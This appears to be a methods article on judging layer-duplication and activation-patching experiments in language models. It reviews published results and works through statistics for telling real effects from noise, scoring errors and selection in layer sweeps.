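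The clearest result of the rerun was a drop in code scores. The unmodified model solved four of the five code questions, but it solved none when layers 8–11, 12–15 or 16–19 were repeated. Chance is unlikely to explain failures at three neighbouring blocks, especially as reasoning scores stayed at 80% or above. Formatting could still be part of the cause, as with the malformed code blocks in Shrestha and colleagues' pruning experiments.

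### Truncation in larger experiments

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, found a similar effect when output was limited to only 50 tokens. They were trying to reproduce a method in which a small router network chooses which layers to skip or repeat for each question. On Qwen3-32B, applying one fixed choice of layers to every question raised accuracy from 16.6% to 33.5% at the fourth of five difficulty levels. They attribute this gain to the model answering before the cut-off, not to better reasoning.

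They traced the router's gain in the original set-up to fixing the answer format. A single fixed choice of layers gained more than the router did. When their prompt already ensured the right format, the router's first choice was always the model's ordinary sequence of layers.

Some gains survive this kind of correction. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B with a block of layers that runs twice, and another copy on the same data without the repetition. They tested both with "budget forcing", which ends the thinking 512 tokens before the limit to leave room for an answer.

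| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K replies finished | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | 54.7% | 72% | 33.0% |
| Repeated block | 61.2% | 76% | 35.1% |
| Twin, budget forcing | 63.8% | 97% | 44.6% |
| Repeated block, budget forcing | 68.5% | 97% | 44.6% |

Budget forcing helped the twin more than repeating the block had. When both models used budget forcing, the lead of the model with the repeated block fell from 6.5 to 4.7 points on GSM8K and from 2.1 to zero on MATH-500. Most of the GSM8K lead therefore doesn't come from finishing in time.

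However, this model had learned to use its repeated block. When Sukthanker and Cameron repeated layers in Qwen3-8B without further training, accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K ($p = 0.06$) and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500 ($p = 0.74$). A small gain on GSM8K is possible, but neither result is statistically significant.

### Why blocks of three layers crashed

The developer repeated four layers at a time because every attempt with three had crashed. Qwen3.5-9B cycles through three layers of DeltaNet, a kind of attention that uses less compute, and one layer of full attention. The developer concluded that duplication in such a model has to preserve this cycle.

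The error messages support a narrower conclusion. A model file stores the weights in arrays called tensors, whose names include the layer number. The errors fit a loading program that uses this number to decide which type of layer to expect. Repeating layers 2–4 gives the sequence

$$0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, 5, \ldots$$

Counting from zero, position 6 now holds a second copy of layer 3, which uses full attention. The ordinary cycle has a DeltaNet layer there, and the program reported a missing DeltaNet tensor. Repeating layers 4–6 puts a DeltaNet layer in position 7, where the cycle has full attention, and the program reported a missing attention tensor.

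Both crashes happened while the model was loading, before any layer ran, because the file did not match what the loader expected. They therefore don't show how a three-layer repeat would perform. *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng's second post, reports results for blocks of one, three and five layers in Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model of the same family that he ran with different software.

### Ng's search and the second measurement

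Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers, which makes 2,080 possible blocks of neighbouring layers. Ng tested these blocks, as well as single layers repeated up to eight times and combinations of several blocks. He also trained a predictor that needed little compute on 4,643 measured configurations and used it to pick promising ones from two million more. He scored each measured configuration on 16 arithmetic questions and 16 scenarios from EQ-Bench, in which the model reads a dialogue and rates the strength of the characters' emotions.

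Because 16 questions are too few for a final claim, Ng measured 397 of the best configurations again on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 scenarios. He kept the four that no smaller configuration could match. The gains below are differences from the unmodified model on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test sets | Repeated layers | Mathematics | Emotional reasoning | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 + 16 | 24–34 (best single block) | +0.120 | +0.090 | +0.210 |
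| 120 + 139 | 33 | +0.018 | +0.095 | +0.112 |
| 120 + 139 | 31–33 | +0.021 | +0.097 | +0.118 |
| 120 + 139 | 30–34 | +0.028 | +0.098 | +0.126 |
| 120 + 139 | 26–33 | +0.028 | +0.101 | +0.129 |

Ng's post gives no remeasured score for layers 24–34, but his table sets an upper limit on it. As the best single block, layers 24–34 should have been among the 397. The block is also larger than the one at 26–33, so it would have joined the final four if its gains had summed to more than +0.129. If Ng ranked the configurations by this sum, as his table suggests, the block's gain fell by at least 39%. The same reasoning applies to the best combination of blocks, whose gains summed to +0.240 on the small sets.

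Part of the fall is to be expected, because the best result among thousands of configurations is usually partly luck. The questions also changed. The small set was mostly cube roots, while the large one has 60 square roots, 30 multiplications and 30 cube roots. As an invented example, suppose duplicating a block adds 0.15 to the score on cube roots and nothing elsewhere. The gain would be 0.11 on a set with 12 cube roots out of 16 questions, but only 0.04 on the large set. A new set with the original mix of questions would have separated this effect from luck.

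The small mathematics set was also nearly too easy. The unmodified model scored 0.876 on it in the sweep of repeated single layers. If this baseline also applies to the blocks, the best block scored 0.996, so the top configurations could hardly be told apart on this set.

The emotional-reasoning gains held up much better, but one was much larger when measured again. Ng's sweep of single layers included layer 33, and no configuration in that sweep gained more than +0.013 on emotional reasoning. On the large set, repeating layer 33 once gained +0.095, at least seven times as much. The 16 scenarios may have missed a real effect.

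The unmodified model may also have scored too low on the large set, for instance because the scorer couldn't parse some of its ratings. Every configuration would then appear to improve. A low baseline would explain why the four gains are nearly equal even though the number of extra layers rises from one to eight, but so would a real effect that comes almost entirely from layer 33. Reading the unmodified model's replies would be a quick way to check for the scoring problem.

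### Partial credit for wrong answers

Ng's arithmetic questions have whole-number answers, and his scorer gives partial credit when only some of the digits are right. For example, a simple scorer of this kind could award the fraction of digits in the correct place. If the answer is 43,167 and the model writes 43,067, the model would score 0.8.

Partial credit makes sense for a set this small. Marking 16 answers right or wrong allows only steps of 0.0625, while a digit-based score can show smaller changes. But an average gain then no longer shows how many answers became right. A rise of 0.120 over 16 questions equals 1.9 full marks. Two answers could have gone from completely wrong to right, or about ten five-digit answers could have gained one correct digit each while remaining wrong. On the large set, a gain of 0.028 equals about three right answers, or 17 more correct digits.

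Partial credit can also reward a change in format. A wrong number usually gets some credit for its correct digits, while a reply without a number gets none. If repeating a layer makes the model state a number more often, its average score can rise even if it gets no more answers right. Also reporting the number of exactly correct answers would make it easy to distinguish this effect from a gain in correct answers.

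Changing the layer sequence may typically make small corrections. Westerhoff and colleagues used a language model to judge how close each wrong answer was to the right one. Close answers could be fixed by some choice of skipped and repeated layers about 1.5 times as often as unrelated ones. They suggest that these changes mostly adjust answers that were already nearly right.

### A circuit in the middle or a gain at the start

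Ng explains his results by dividing the model into three stages: early layers turn text into an internal form, middle layers reason in that form, and late layers turn it back into text. In this account, roughly layers 30–34 contain a circuit that carries out a complete step of reasoning, and repeating those layers gives the model a second pass at that step.

Some evidence supports this. All four configurations that survived the second measurement repeat a single block within layers 26–34, and all include layer 33. None of the more elaborate combinations did better for its size. Work on other models points to a similar region. In their summary of *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Sukthanker and Cameron put the best place to repeat layers at 45–60% of the model's depth across nine architectures. Westerhoff and colleagues found that repeating layers 18–22 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B improved its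 accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro. They scored the answer letters directly, so truncation cannot explain that gain.

But a letter score can rise simply because a layer change favours the position of the right option. Westerhoff and colleagues found this in many of the layer changes they had selected for fixing individual MMLU-Pro questions. When they shuffled the options, accuracy was lower with these changes than without them. They did not report this check for layers 18–22.

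*One Layer, +12%*, another self-published sweep, by Austin's Nerdy Things, used Ng's small question sets on Qwen3-4B and also found its most productive region in the middle. Fourteen of 35 single-layer repeats beat the baseline, which is fewer than half, so the count by itself is no evidence of a benefit. The highest score came from repeating layers 14–35, which include the model's last layer. Under the three-stage account, this should fail because it feeds vectors that are ready for output back into a middle layer. The results were not measured again on larger question sets.

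Much of this evidence shows that middle layers tolerate repetition, which is easier to explain than a gain in performance. Ng himself points out that a block's output must resemble its input for the model to run it again without harm. Repeating middle layers can still do harm. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) replaced a run of middle layers in Llama2-7B with repeated passes through the central one. The model performed much worse than when it skipped those layers, because the repetition pushed the vectors away from what later layers could use.

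*Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in the Findings of EMNLP, found the gains in early layers instead. The study duplicated single layers in four Pythia models with 70 million to one billion parameters. Repeating a layer in the first tenth of the model raised scores on ten tasks by an average of 8.8% relative to the original. Repeating middle layers had mixed effects, and repeating late layers tended to lower scores. Repeating the first layer also raised scores in two larger models, by 8.4% in Pythia 6.9B and 6.8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

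The paper's scorer compared the probabilities of the listed answers, so the gain could not have come from a parser or a token limit. The tasks are small, though, with as few as 39 questions, and relative changes can make small differences look large. For example, Pythia 160M's score rose from 0.25 to 0.34 on a task with 86 questions, which is a relative gain of 36% but only about eight more right answers. Elsewhere, the paper reports a 7% gain for the same model, task and duplication, which does not match these scores.

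The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because Eyal and colleagues repeated one layer at a time, while the failures near the start of other models mostly involve longer blocks. In Qwen3-8B, Westerhoff and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when a repeated block included layers from both sides of layer 6. In the Qwen3-4B sweep, repeating layer 2 or layer 5 alone gave a small improvement. The tasks and scoring also differ, and *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that both affect which layers appear to matter. A direct comparison would need to repeat early and middle blocks of the same length in one model and score them on the same questions.

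## Which checks on individual items separate a real effect from noise?

A layer curve reduces thousands of answers to a few dozen numbers, but the changed answers behind one peak are usually few enough to read. In the invented running example, the number of correct answers rises from 140 to 146 at the best layer because nine items become correct and three become incorrect. The checks start with the code, because grading the output of a broken patch wastes time.

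| Step | Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patch a run with its own activations | Errors in the patching code |
| 2 | Run and score the unmodified model several times | Variation that occurs without any intervention |
| 3 | List the items whose text or mark changed | Marks that changed although the text did not |
| 4 | Regrade those items blind and with a second scorer | Scoring errors, and the grader's own expectations |
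| 5 | Count empty, cut-off and unreadable answers at each layer | Changes in format or length |
| 6 | Look for the same items at neighbouring layers and under other wordings | An accident of one layer or one wording |
| 7 | Try control layers, and random directions of equal size | Effects that any disturbance would have |

### Patching a run with its own activations

Self-patching saves an activation and writes it back to the same place in the same run, which should leave the output unchanged. A steering experiment can do the equivalent check with a strength of zero, and a duplication experiment can run the modified loading code without repeating a layer. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often uses a word that the prompt forbids. One routine check was that the patching code reproduced the original probability exactly when there was nothing to patch.

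This test catches activations patched into the wrong layer. Some programs return a list of hidden states that begins with the embedding, so entry 12 is the stream after twelve layers. If the program also counts layers from zero, layer 12 is the thirteenth. An experimenter who overwrites that layer's output with entry 12 effectively skips the layer. The resulting curve may look plausible because the stream changes little from one layer to the next. A self-patch would reveal the mistake by changing the model's output.

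Code that never applies the patch also passes this test, so a second test should produce a known change. For example, replacing the whole residual stream at one layer with that of another prompt of the same length should reproduce the other prompt's output.

The self-patch should also run in the middle of the sweep, after other patches. In the first version of Rana's experiments, each patch reused a cached state that earlier patches had altered. A self-patch at the start, with a fresh cache, would not have revealed this error. Rana corrected it, along with several others, and reran all the experiments.

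### A patch that recovered too much

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, ran each of 300 questions twice, once followed by a correct one-token answer and once by a wrong one. In the patching experiment, Marín replaced the residual stream entering one layer of the wrong-answer run with the one from the correct-answer run, then measured the normalised recovery of the correct token's logit.

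In StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery was about 1 at every layer, including the first, and averaged 1.38 on one group of questions. Marín took the recovery at the first layer and the values above 1 as signs of an invalid patch, and excluded the model from the causal analysis. Marín attributes the problem to StableLM storing its layers under a different name in the code, so that the saved states do not line up with the layers that receive them. Marín has not yet rerun the model with corrected code. A self-patch would test this explanation directly.

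However, a working patch should produce strong recovery at the first layer here. As the paper describes them, the two runs differ only in their last token. Activations at earlier positions cannot depend on that token, so they are identical in both runs. Replacing the full stream at any layer therefore makes the rest of the computation identical to the correct-answer run, and recovery should be 1 at every layer in every model. The value of 1.38 is still a sign of an error.

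Average recovery in LLaMA-2 13B was about zero, and this needs explaining. Marín considered the patch valid there and in Mistral 7B, and concluded that no single layer restores the correct answer. The code may have patched only some positions, but not just the question's tokens, because that would give exactly zero each time and the LLaMA-2 values had a standard deviation of nearly 1. The null result needs a rerun as much as the StableLM result does.

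Earlier versions of the same code had a separate fault involving hooks, which are pieces of code that run whenever the model reaches a chosen layer. When set to return hidden states, a recent version of the Transformers library installed its own hooks on every layer. These could conflict with the patching hook and cause an endless loop or, worse, silently return missing values.

A missing logit can distort a layer curve if the program counts it as a wrong answer, or if it leaves the item out and averages over fewer questions at some layers. A self-patch test can also fail to detect missing values. In most programming languages, any comparison with a missing number is false, so a test that fails only when the difference is above 0.001 will pass. The test should instead pass only when the difference is below 0.001, so that a missing value makes it fail.

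### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much the results change when the same condition is run and scored again. Rescoring the saved replies shows how much of that change comes from the scorer. Running the model again adds the variation in the replies.

Replies can vary even at temperature 0, because computers round the result of each addition and the order of the additions affects the rounding. For example, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 (BF16) cannot represent 257, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 256 + 2 = 258.

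*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains how batching prompts can change a model's answer. The order in which fast inference code adds numbers depends on the size of the computation, which depends on how many prompts it processes together. The model can therefore give tokens slightly different scores when the same prompt is run alone and in a batch. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply builds on that token.

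*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and type of processors and the batch size could all change BF16 replies at temperature 0. The effect on scores can be large. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature 0 varied by double-digit percentages between runs.

Rana measured this noise by evaluating 250 prompts in different batches. The probability of the next token differed by a median of 0.003, but by 0.04 at the 90th percentile and by 0.18 at most. A change of 0.03 on one prompt could therefore easily be noise. Averages over many prompts are more reliable. If errors are independent, an average over 125 prompts would have a standard error of only 0.006, even if a tenth of the differences were 0.18 and the rest 0.04. Batch noise therefore cannot explain Rana's main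 patching effect, an average rise of 0.38 at the last layer in prompts where the model had obeyed the instruction.

A mismatch in batch size can shift a whole layer curve. Patching code often handles one prompt at a time, while the ordinary baseline may run in batches of 64, so every patched layer differs from the baseline in batch size as well as in the patch. Using self-patched runs as the baseline avoids this, since they go through the same code. Identical batches on the same machine may also give identical replies, which makes the noise floor look like zero. Shuffling the questions between repeats helps prevent this.

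Suppose five runs of the unmodified model in the invented example get 138, 141, 140, 139 and 142 answers right. Their standard deviation is 1.6, so the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 2.2. The rise of six is 2.7 times that. This would be fairly convincing for a layer chosen in advance, but it is less convincing for the best of 32 layers.

### The items that changed

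The next step is to compare the baseline and patched replies for each item and sort the items by whether the text, the mark or both changed. If the mark changed but the text did not, the scorer is inconsistent. If the text changed, the first difference is often informative. A different digit partway through a calculation suggests a change in the arithmetic, while a different opening phrase may have affected only the scorer.

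Recording how close the model was to giving a different answer also helps. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) asked 41 open models multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. The gap between the two most probable options predicted which questions would get a different answer after reordering, with a median AUC of 0.85. Almost any disturbance might change the answer to a question with a small gap. If all nine gained items were near ties in the baseline, they provide little evidence about the patched layer.

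### Blind regrading

Someone then grades the changed items by hand. In the running example, the twelve discordant items have 24 replies, one baseline and one patched reply for each item. The grader should see the replies in random order, without being told the layer or condition, because someone who expects the patch to help may grade patched replies more generously. Including a few replies twice shows how consistent the grader is.

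A second scorer should grade the same replies, preferably one that makes different kinds of mistakes, such as a judge model if the first scorer was a parser. Any reply the two grade differently should be checked again.

Suppose the grader finds that in four of the nine gained items, the model gave the right answer both times but the program could not read the baseline reply. That leaves five gained items and three lost ones. The baseline score rises from 140 to 144 and the patched score stays at 146, so the effect shrinks from three percentage points to one.

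The lost items need the same scrutiny as the gained ones. If two of the three losses also turned out to be scoring errors, the result would be five against one. An experimenter who regraded only the gains would miss this and underestimate the effect. Someone who hoped for a large effect could overestimate it by regrading only the losses.

### Why the unchanged items need an audit

Regrading the discordant items can remove or reverse gains and losses, but it cannot find new ones. The program gave 188 items the same mark both times, but on some of them the model may have gone from a wrong answer to a right one that the program could not read, or from a right answer to a wrong one that the program accepted.

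A small sample gives limited reassurance. If the grader checks 40 of the 188 items at random and finds no hidden changes, there could still be as many as twelve at the 95% confidence level, which equals the original number of discordant items. Ruling out five or more would take a sample of about 85.

The side-by-side comparison can reduce this work, because an item with identical text in both runs cannot have changed in correctness, although its mark may be wrong in both. If only 60 of the 188 items have different text, the grader can check all 60 and skip the rest.

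Unchanged items also provide a base rate for any explanation of the changed ones. If the patched reply is shorter in seven of the nine gained items, that does little to explain the gains when most of the unchanged replies are shorter too. In Rana's study, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to the phrase "Do not" in 90% of the prompts where it used the word, but also in 93% of the prompts where it obeyed. The pattern therefore does little to explain the failures. The first version of the paper did not include this comparison.

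### Empty, cut-off and unreadable answers

A table of failed replies at each layer is easy to make if the scorer records why it rejected each answer. These invented counts continue the example.

| Run | Marked correct | No number found | Cut off | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 140 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Layer before the peak | 141 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Peak layer | 146 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Layer after the peak | 139 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

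The program found a number in four more replies at the peak than in the baseline, which matches the four scoring errors found by regrading. If the experimenter had made this table first, the drop from nine to five would have shown which replies to read. A sharp change in any of these columns at the same layer as a peak or dip is a reason to suspect the format.

The column total can hide changes in opposite directions. If the patch makes five unreadable replies readable and five readable ones unreadable, the total stays the same while the marks change on up to ten items. The item list from the earlier step would show these changes.

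Experiments that read logits instead of text can have a similar problem. In Marín's results for Qwen2 1.5B, the correct and incorrect tokens had equal probability at every layer. According to the paper, the likely cause is that the model's tokenizer split some answers into several tokens, so the experiment read activations in the middle of an answer. Printing the token at the measured position for every item would reveal this. Rana routinely runs a similar check, converting the selected tokens back to text to confirm that they are the intended words.

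### Neighbouring layers and other wordings

Because the residual stream changes gradually, patches at neighbouring layers should often change the same items, though some overlap is expected by chance. In the running example, the baseline has 60 items marked wrong. If a patch at one layer changes nine of these to right and a patch at the next layer changes eight, random gains would overlap on 1.2 items on average. An overlap of six would suggest a common cause.

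That cause may be the baseline run. If the unmodified model missed a question that it usually answers correctly, the item would appear as a gain at nearly every layer. Near ties would also turn up repeatedly. Comparing both layers with a second baseline run removes the overlap caused by the first baseline, and the repeated runs from the noise-floor step identify many of the items that change easily.

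A lack of overlap doesn't disprove an effect, since one layer may do something its neighbours do not. Zhao similarly says that patching in general can't establish that a location is irrelevant when a patch fails, or that it is the only cause when one succeeds. Zhao also recommends testing the effect on prompt families that the experimenter did not use to find it.

An arithmetic question such as "47 + 38 =" can be reworded as "What is 38 plus 47?" The unmodified model also has to answer the new version, because the wording alone may change its answer. If the patch corrects the item in both versions, the gain is less likely to depend on the form of the prompt.

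Testing a new wording also means running the model again, which can change some answers by itself. Ok and colleagues measured the two effects separately for three closed models. They gave each model the same multiple-choice questions twice in one order and then in three other orders, and calculated the share of questions on which two calls gave different answers.

| Model | Same order, asked again | Options reordered | Any change across four orders |
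|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| gpt-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

gpt-6-luna was the only model in which reordering the options changed the answers clearly more often than repeating the questions did, by about four percentage points. Without the repetitions, an experimenter might have attributed all of the 21% to the order of the options.

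It isn't fair to compare the last column with a single repeat, because an answer has more chances to change over four calls than over two. The same applies to layer sweeps. If a random 4% of the marks changed in each of 32 patched runs, independently of the other runs, 73% of the items would change at least once. The real figure would probably be lower because the same near ties change repeatedly. To measure how many items change at random over a whole sweep, the experimenter needs 32 repeats of the baseline.

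### Control layers and random directions

A gain that survives regrading may still not depend on the particular layer or on what the patch contains. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls to check this when patching attention heads. The first takes activations from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, so any remaining effect cannot depend on the particular tokens. The second patches the same number of randomly chosen heads outside the suspected circuit. The original patch has to outperform both controls.

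*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) applied similar controls to sign errors. In long calculations, language models sometimes write a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, and continue correctly from there. The experiment gave each model its own solution up to the wrong sign and compared the logits of the two signs, so it needed no parser and length limits could not affect it.

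They built a "sign direction", a unit vector $\hat d$, from the difference between the model's output weights for the minus and plus tokens. At one layer at a time, they then changed the layer's output $h$ to

$$h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d.$$

A dose of $\alpha = 1$ removes the layer's contribution in this direction, and $\alpha = 2$ reverses it. The outcome measured was how often the model then preferred the other sign. The table gives the results on determinant problems at $\alpha = 2$.

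| Model | Cases | Best of the suspected layers | Two control layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 204 | 32 (layer 79) | 1 and 2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 215 | 18 (layer 60) | 3 and 2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 223 | 6 (layer 39) | 1 and 1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 143 | 1 (layer 78) | 0 and 0 |

A random direction flipped no cases in any model, though the published figures for it appear to be for a dose of 1, at which Llama's layer 79 flipped 13. The Llama result passes this check, with 32 flips against at most two in its control layers. Gemma's other suspected layer, 58, flipped three of 215 cases, the same number as one of its control layers, so this test provides no evidence for it.

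A weak result from changing a single layer is not conclusive. In Qwen, changing either of the two suspected layers alone flipped at most one case, but changing both at a dose of 3 flipped 11 of 39 determinant errors in which the model had written a minus. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to several layers pushing toward the same sign. Across all five models and two types of problem, this stronger intervention flipped 294 of 923 such errors, while a random direction of the same size flipped one.

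These controls are weaker than they look. Layer 79 is the last layer of Llama-3.3-70B, so its output goes almost directly into the scores of the two signs. Changing that output along a direction built from those same scores is bound to affect them. A random direction in 8,192 dimensions typically overlaps with the sign direction by only about 1%, so it would have hardly any direct effect on the scores. The random-direction control rules out a general disturbance, but it does not show that the sign direction has a special role in the model's reasoning.

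The control layers received the same dose, but the resulting change may have been smaller. The formula multiplies the dose by the layer's existing contribution in the sign direction, which may be very small in a middle layer. A stricter control would subtract a vector of the same length at layer 50 as at layer 79. The match would still be imperfect because the residual stream usually grows with depth, so the same vector would be a larger relative change at layer 50.

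The choice of control can change how a result is interpreted. When Agarwal and colleagues disabled five suspected layers together in Phi-4, the wrong sign's lead fell by 0.19 logits. When they disabled random sets of five layers, it fell by an average of 2.70 logits. Disabling the suspected layers therefore had a much weaker effect than disabling layers at random, though a comparison with zero alone might have suggested a small effect in the expected direction.

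They also tested the intervention on correct answers. In Llama, it changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs to plus signs and left all 72 correct plus signs alone. The effect is real, but the intervention removes the model's tendency to write a minus, whether or not a minus is right. If they had tested it only on errors, it would have looked like a way to correct mistakes.

A patch can also produce large effects by creating activations that never occur in normal use. To detect this, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, measures how far a patched activation lies from the average of normal ones, allowing for how much they usually vary in each direction. It flags distances above 2 and treats any large effect from a flagged patch as possibly spurious.

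That threshold would be far too low for a whole activation vector, unless the library rescales the distance first. If normal activations follow a bell-shaped distribution in $d$ dimensions, their typical distance from the average is about $\sqrt{d}$, or 64 for a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the threshold would flag nearly all of them. A safer check flags a patched activation only if it lies farther from the average than, say, 99% of normal activations that were not used to calculate that average.

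## How large must an effect be in a sweep over many layers?

In the invented example, patching one layer changed nine of 200 answers from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. An experimenter who chose that layer before the sweep needs much less evidence of an effect than one who picked it as the best of 32.

### One layer chosen in advance

If a patch does nothing for accuracy, an item whose mark changes is as likely to be a gain as a loss. McNemar's exact test therefore compares the discordant items with tosses of a fair coin. With $b$ gained and $c$ lost items, and $b > c$,

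$$p = 2\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}.$$

This p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven, in either direction, when the patch has no effect. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of twelve tosses, 299 contain nine or more heads, so $p = 2 \times 299/4096 = 0.15$ for nine gains and three losses. After hand regrading left five gains and three losses, $p = 0.73$. Both values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Getting below it requires at least six gains if there are no losses ($p = 0.03$), and at least twelve if there are three.

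The test doesn't use the 188 unchanged items, so nine against three would give the same p-value in a set of 2,000 questions, where the net gain would be only 0.3 points. It therefore helps to report an interval for the size of the effect too. On 200 questions the gain is 3 points with a standard error of 1.7, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 6.4. Ignoring the pairing and comparing 140/200 with 146/200 as separate samples would give a standard error of 4.5 points.

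Many programs replace the exact calculation with a normal approximation, which gives p-values that are too small when few items change. For nine changes against three, it gives $p = 0.08$ instead of 0.15. For nine against two, it gives 0.035, which looks significant, while the exact value is 0.065. The relevant sample size is the number of discordant items, so a set of several thousand questions can still be a small sample.

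A bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the items many times, can mislead in the same way. *CogEEGAgent* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could match requests for brain-recording analyses to the right procedure. The model matched 39 of 40 requests, and a keyword-based program matched 33. The bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 2.5 to 28.6 percentage points, which excludes zero, but the exact paired test gave $p = 0.070$. With these totals, that p-value corresponds to seven requests that only the model got right and one that only the program got right. Hou and colleagues treat the advantage as descriptive, which seems sensible when the results differed on only eight requests.

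### The best of 32 layers

If no layer has any effect and the experimenter runs 32 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here $0.05/32 = 0.0016$. Ten gained items and none lost give $p = 0.0020$, which is slightly above this threshold. A significant result requires at least eleven gained items if none are lost, or eighteen if three are lost.

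A nine-to-three split is far smaller than the effect required. If each of 32 inactive layers changed twelve marks at random, independently of the others, at least one layer would do that well or better in 91% of sweeps.

Experimenters often vary more than the layer. Testing 32 layers with five steering strengths and three metrics makes 480 comparisons, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.0001. A result with no losses then needs fifteen gains to pass.

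Suppose 6% of the marks change at random between any two runs. On 200 questions, that is 12 changed marks, and the net difference in score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{12} = 3.5$ questions, or 1.7 percentage points. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 32 layers would appear to gain about 3.6 points by chance, more than the 3 points in the example.

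The layers are not independent, because they share a baseline run. If every run is equally noisy, half of the variance in each difference comes from the baseline. The part that differs between layers then has a standard deviation of 1.2 points instead of 1.7, and the best layer gains 2.5 points on average. When the baseline is one standard deviation too low, also 1.2 points, the best layer gains about 3.8 points. Averaging five baseline runs reduces the baseline's standard deviation to about half a point.

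A shared baseline also makes it hard to interpret how many layers show a gain. With 32 inactive layers, the baseline is one of 33 equally noisy runs and is equally likely to take any rank among them. Ignoring ties, the number of layers that beat the baseline is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 32. At least 25 of the 32 layers would beat it by chance in 8 of 33 sweeps, or 24%.

Selection also exaggerates the size of real effects. On 200 questions with 6% of marks changing, a layer needs a net gain of about 5.5 points to pass the Bonferroni threshold. If its true gain is 2 points, the measured gain in any sweep that detects it will be more than twice the true size. This is one reason the gains in Ng's search over duplicated layers shrank on larger question sets.

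### How many items a small effect needs

Let $\delta$ be the true net gain as a share of all items, and $\psi$ the share of items whose marks change in either direction. The usual sample-size formula for paired data is

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{\psi} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the threshold for the p-value, $1-\beta$ is the power (the chance of detecting the effect), and $z$ is the corresponding point on the normal curve. For $\delta = 0.02$, $\psi = 0.06$ and 80% power, $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.84. A single planned layer has $z_{1-\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and needs about 1,200 items. After a Bonferroni correction for 32 layers, $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 3.16 and the number doubles to about 2,400.

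| True gain | Marks that change | Items for one planned layer | Items for 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6% | 4,700 | 9,600 |
| 2 points | 6% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 3 points | 6% | 520 | 1,070 |
| 1 point | 12% | 9,400 | 19,200 |
| 2 points | 12% | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| 3 points | 12% | 1,040 | 2,130 |

Searching 32 layers takes about twice as many items as testing one, while detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many. Reducing the noise can be easier than adding items, since halving the share of marks that change halves the number of items needed. A more consistent scorer or a fixed batch size may therefore help a sweep as much as a second question set.

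The 200 questions in the invented example are far too few for a search corrected for multiple comparisons. Even if the patch had a true effect of six points, gaining 6% of items on average and losing none, it would reach the required eleven gains only about two thirds of the time.

### Clustered items

These calculations assume that the items are independent. Questions made from one template, about one passage or with one persona often change together. If each cluster has $m$ items and the changes within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

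$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Two hundred questions, four from each of 50 templates, have a factor of 1.9 when $\rho = 0.3$, so they carry about as much information as 105 independent questions.

Repeated runs are the extreme case of dependent observations. Hou and colleagues ran each of their 40 requests three times under each of two conditions. The three runs always gave the same decision, for totals of 117 and 99 out of 120. The conditions differed on eight requests, seven in one direction and one in the other, which gives $p = 0.070$. Treating the 120 runs as independent would change the split to 21 against three and the result to $p = 0.0003$, without any new information. They used the 40 distinct requests instead. Those requests also came from only ten templates, and an interval computed by resampling blocks of templates included zero.

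Clustering can change the result of a whole layer sweep. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) studied how Mistral-7B predicts the survey answers of demographic groups. For each pair of groups, the experiment copied the activations at the token that identifies the group from one group's prompt into the other's. It then measured how far the prediction moved towards the first group's real answers. Robbani did this at each of 32 layers for six combinations of attributes, such as race with political ideology. Each combination had 240 items, with 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair.

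When the 240 items were treated as independent, four of the six combinations had a best layer with $p < 0.05$, even after correction for the 32 layers. None did when the 12 pairs were the units of analysis. For race with political ideology, the p-value of the best layer rose from 0.0005 to 0.066. For race with religion, the best layer changed from layer 1 to layer 8.

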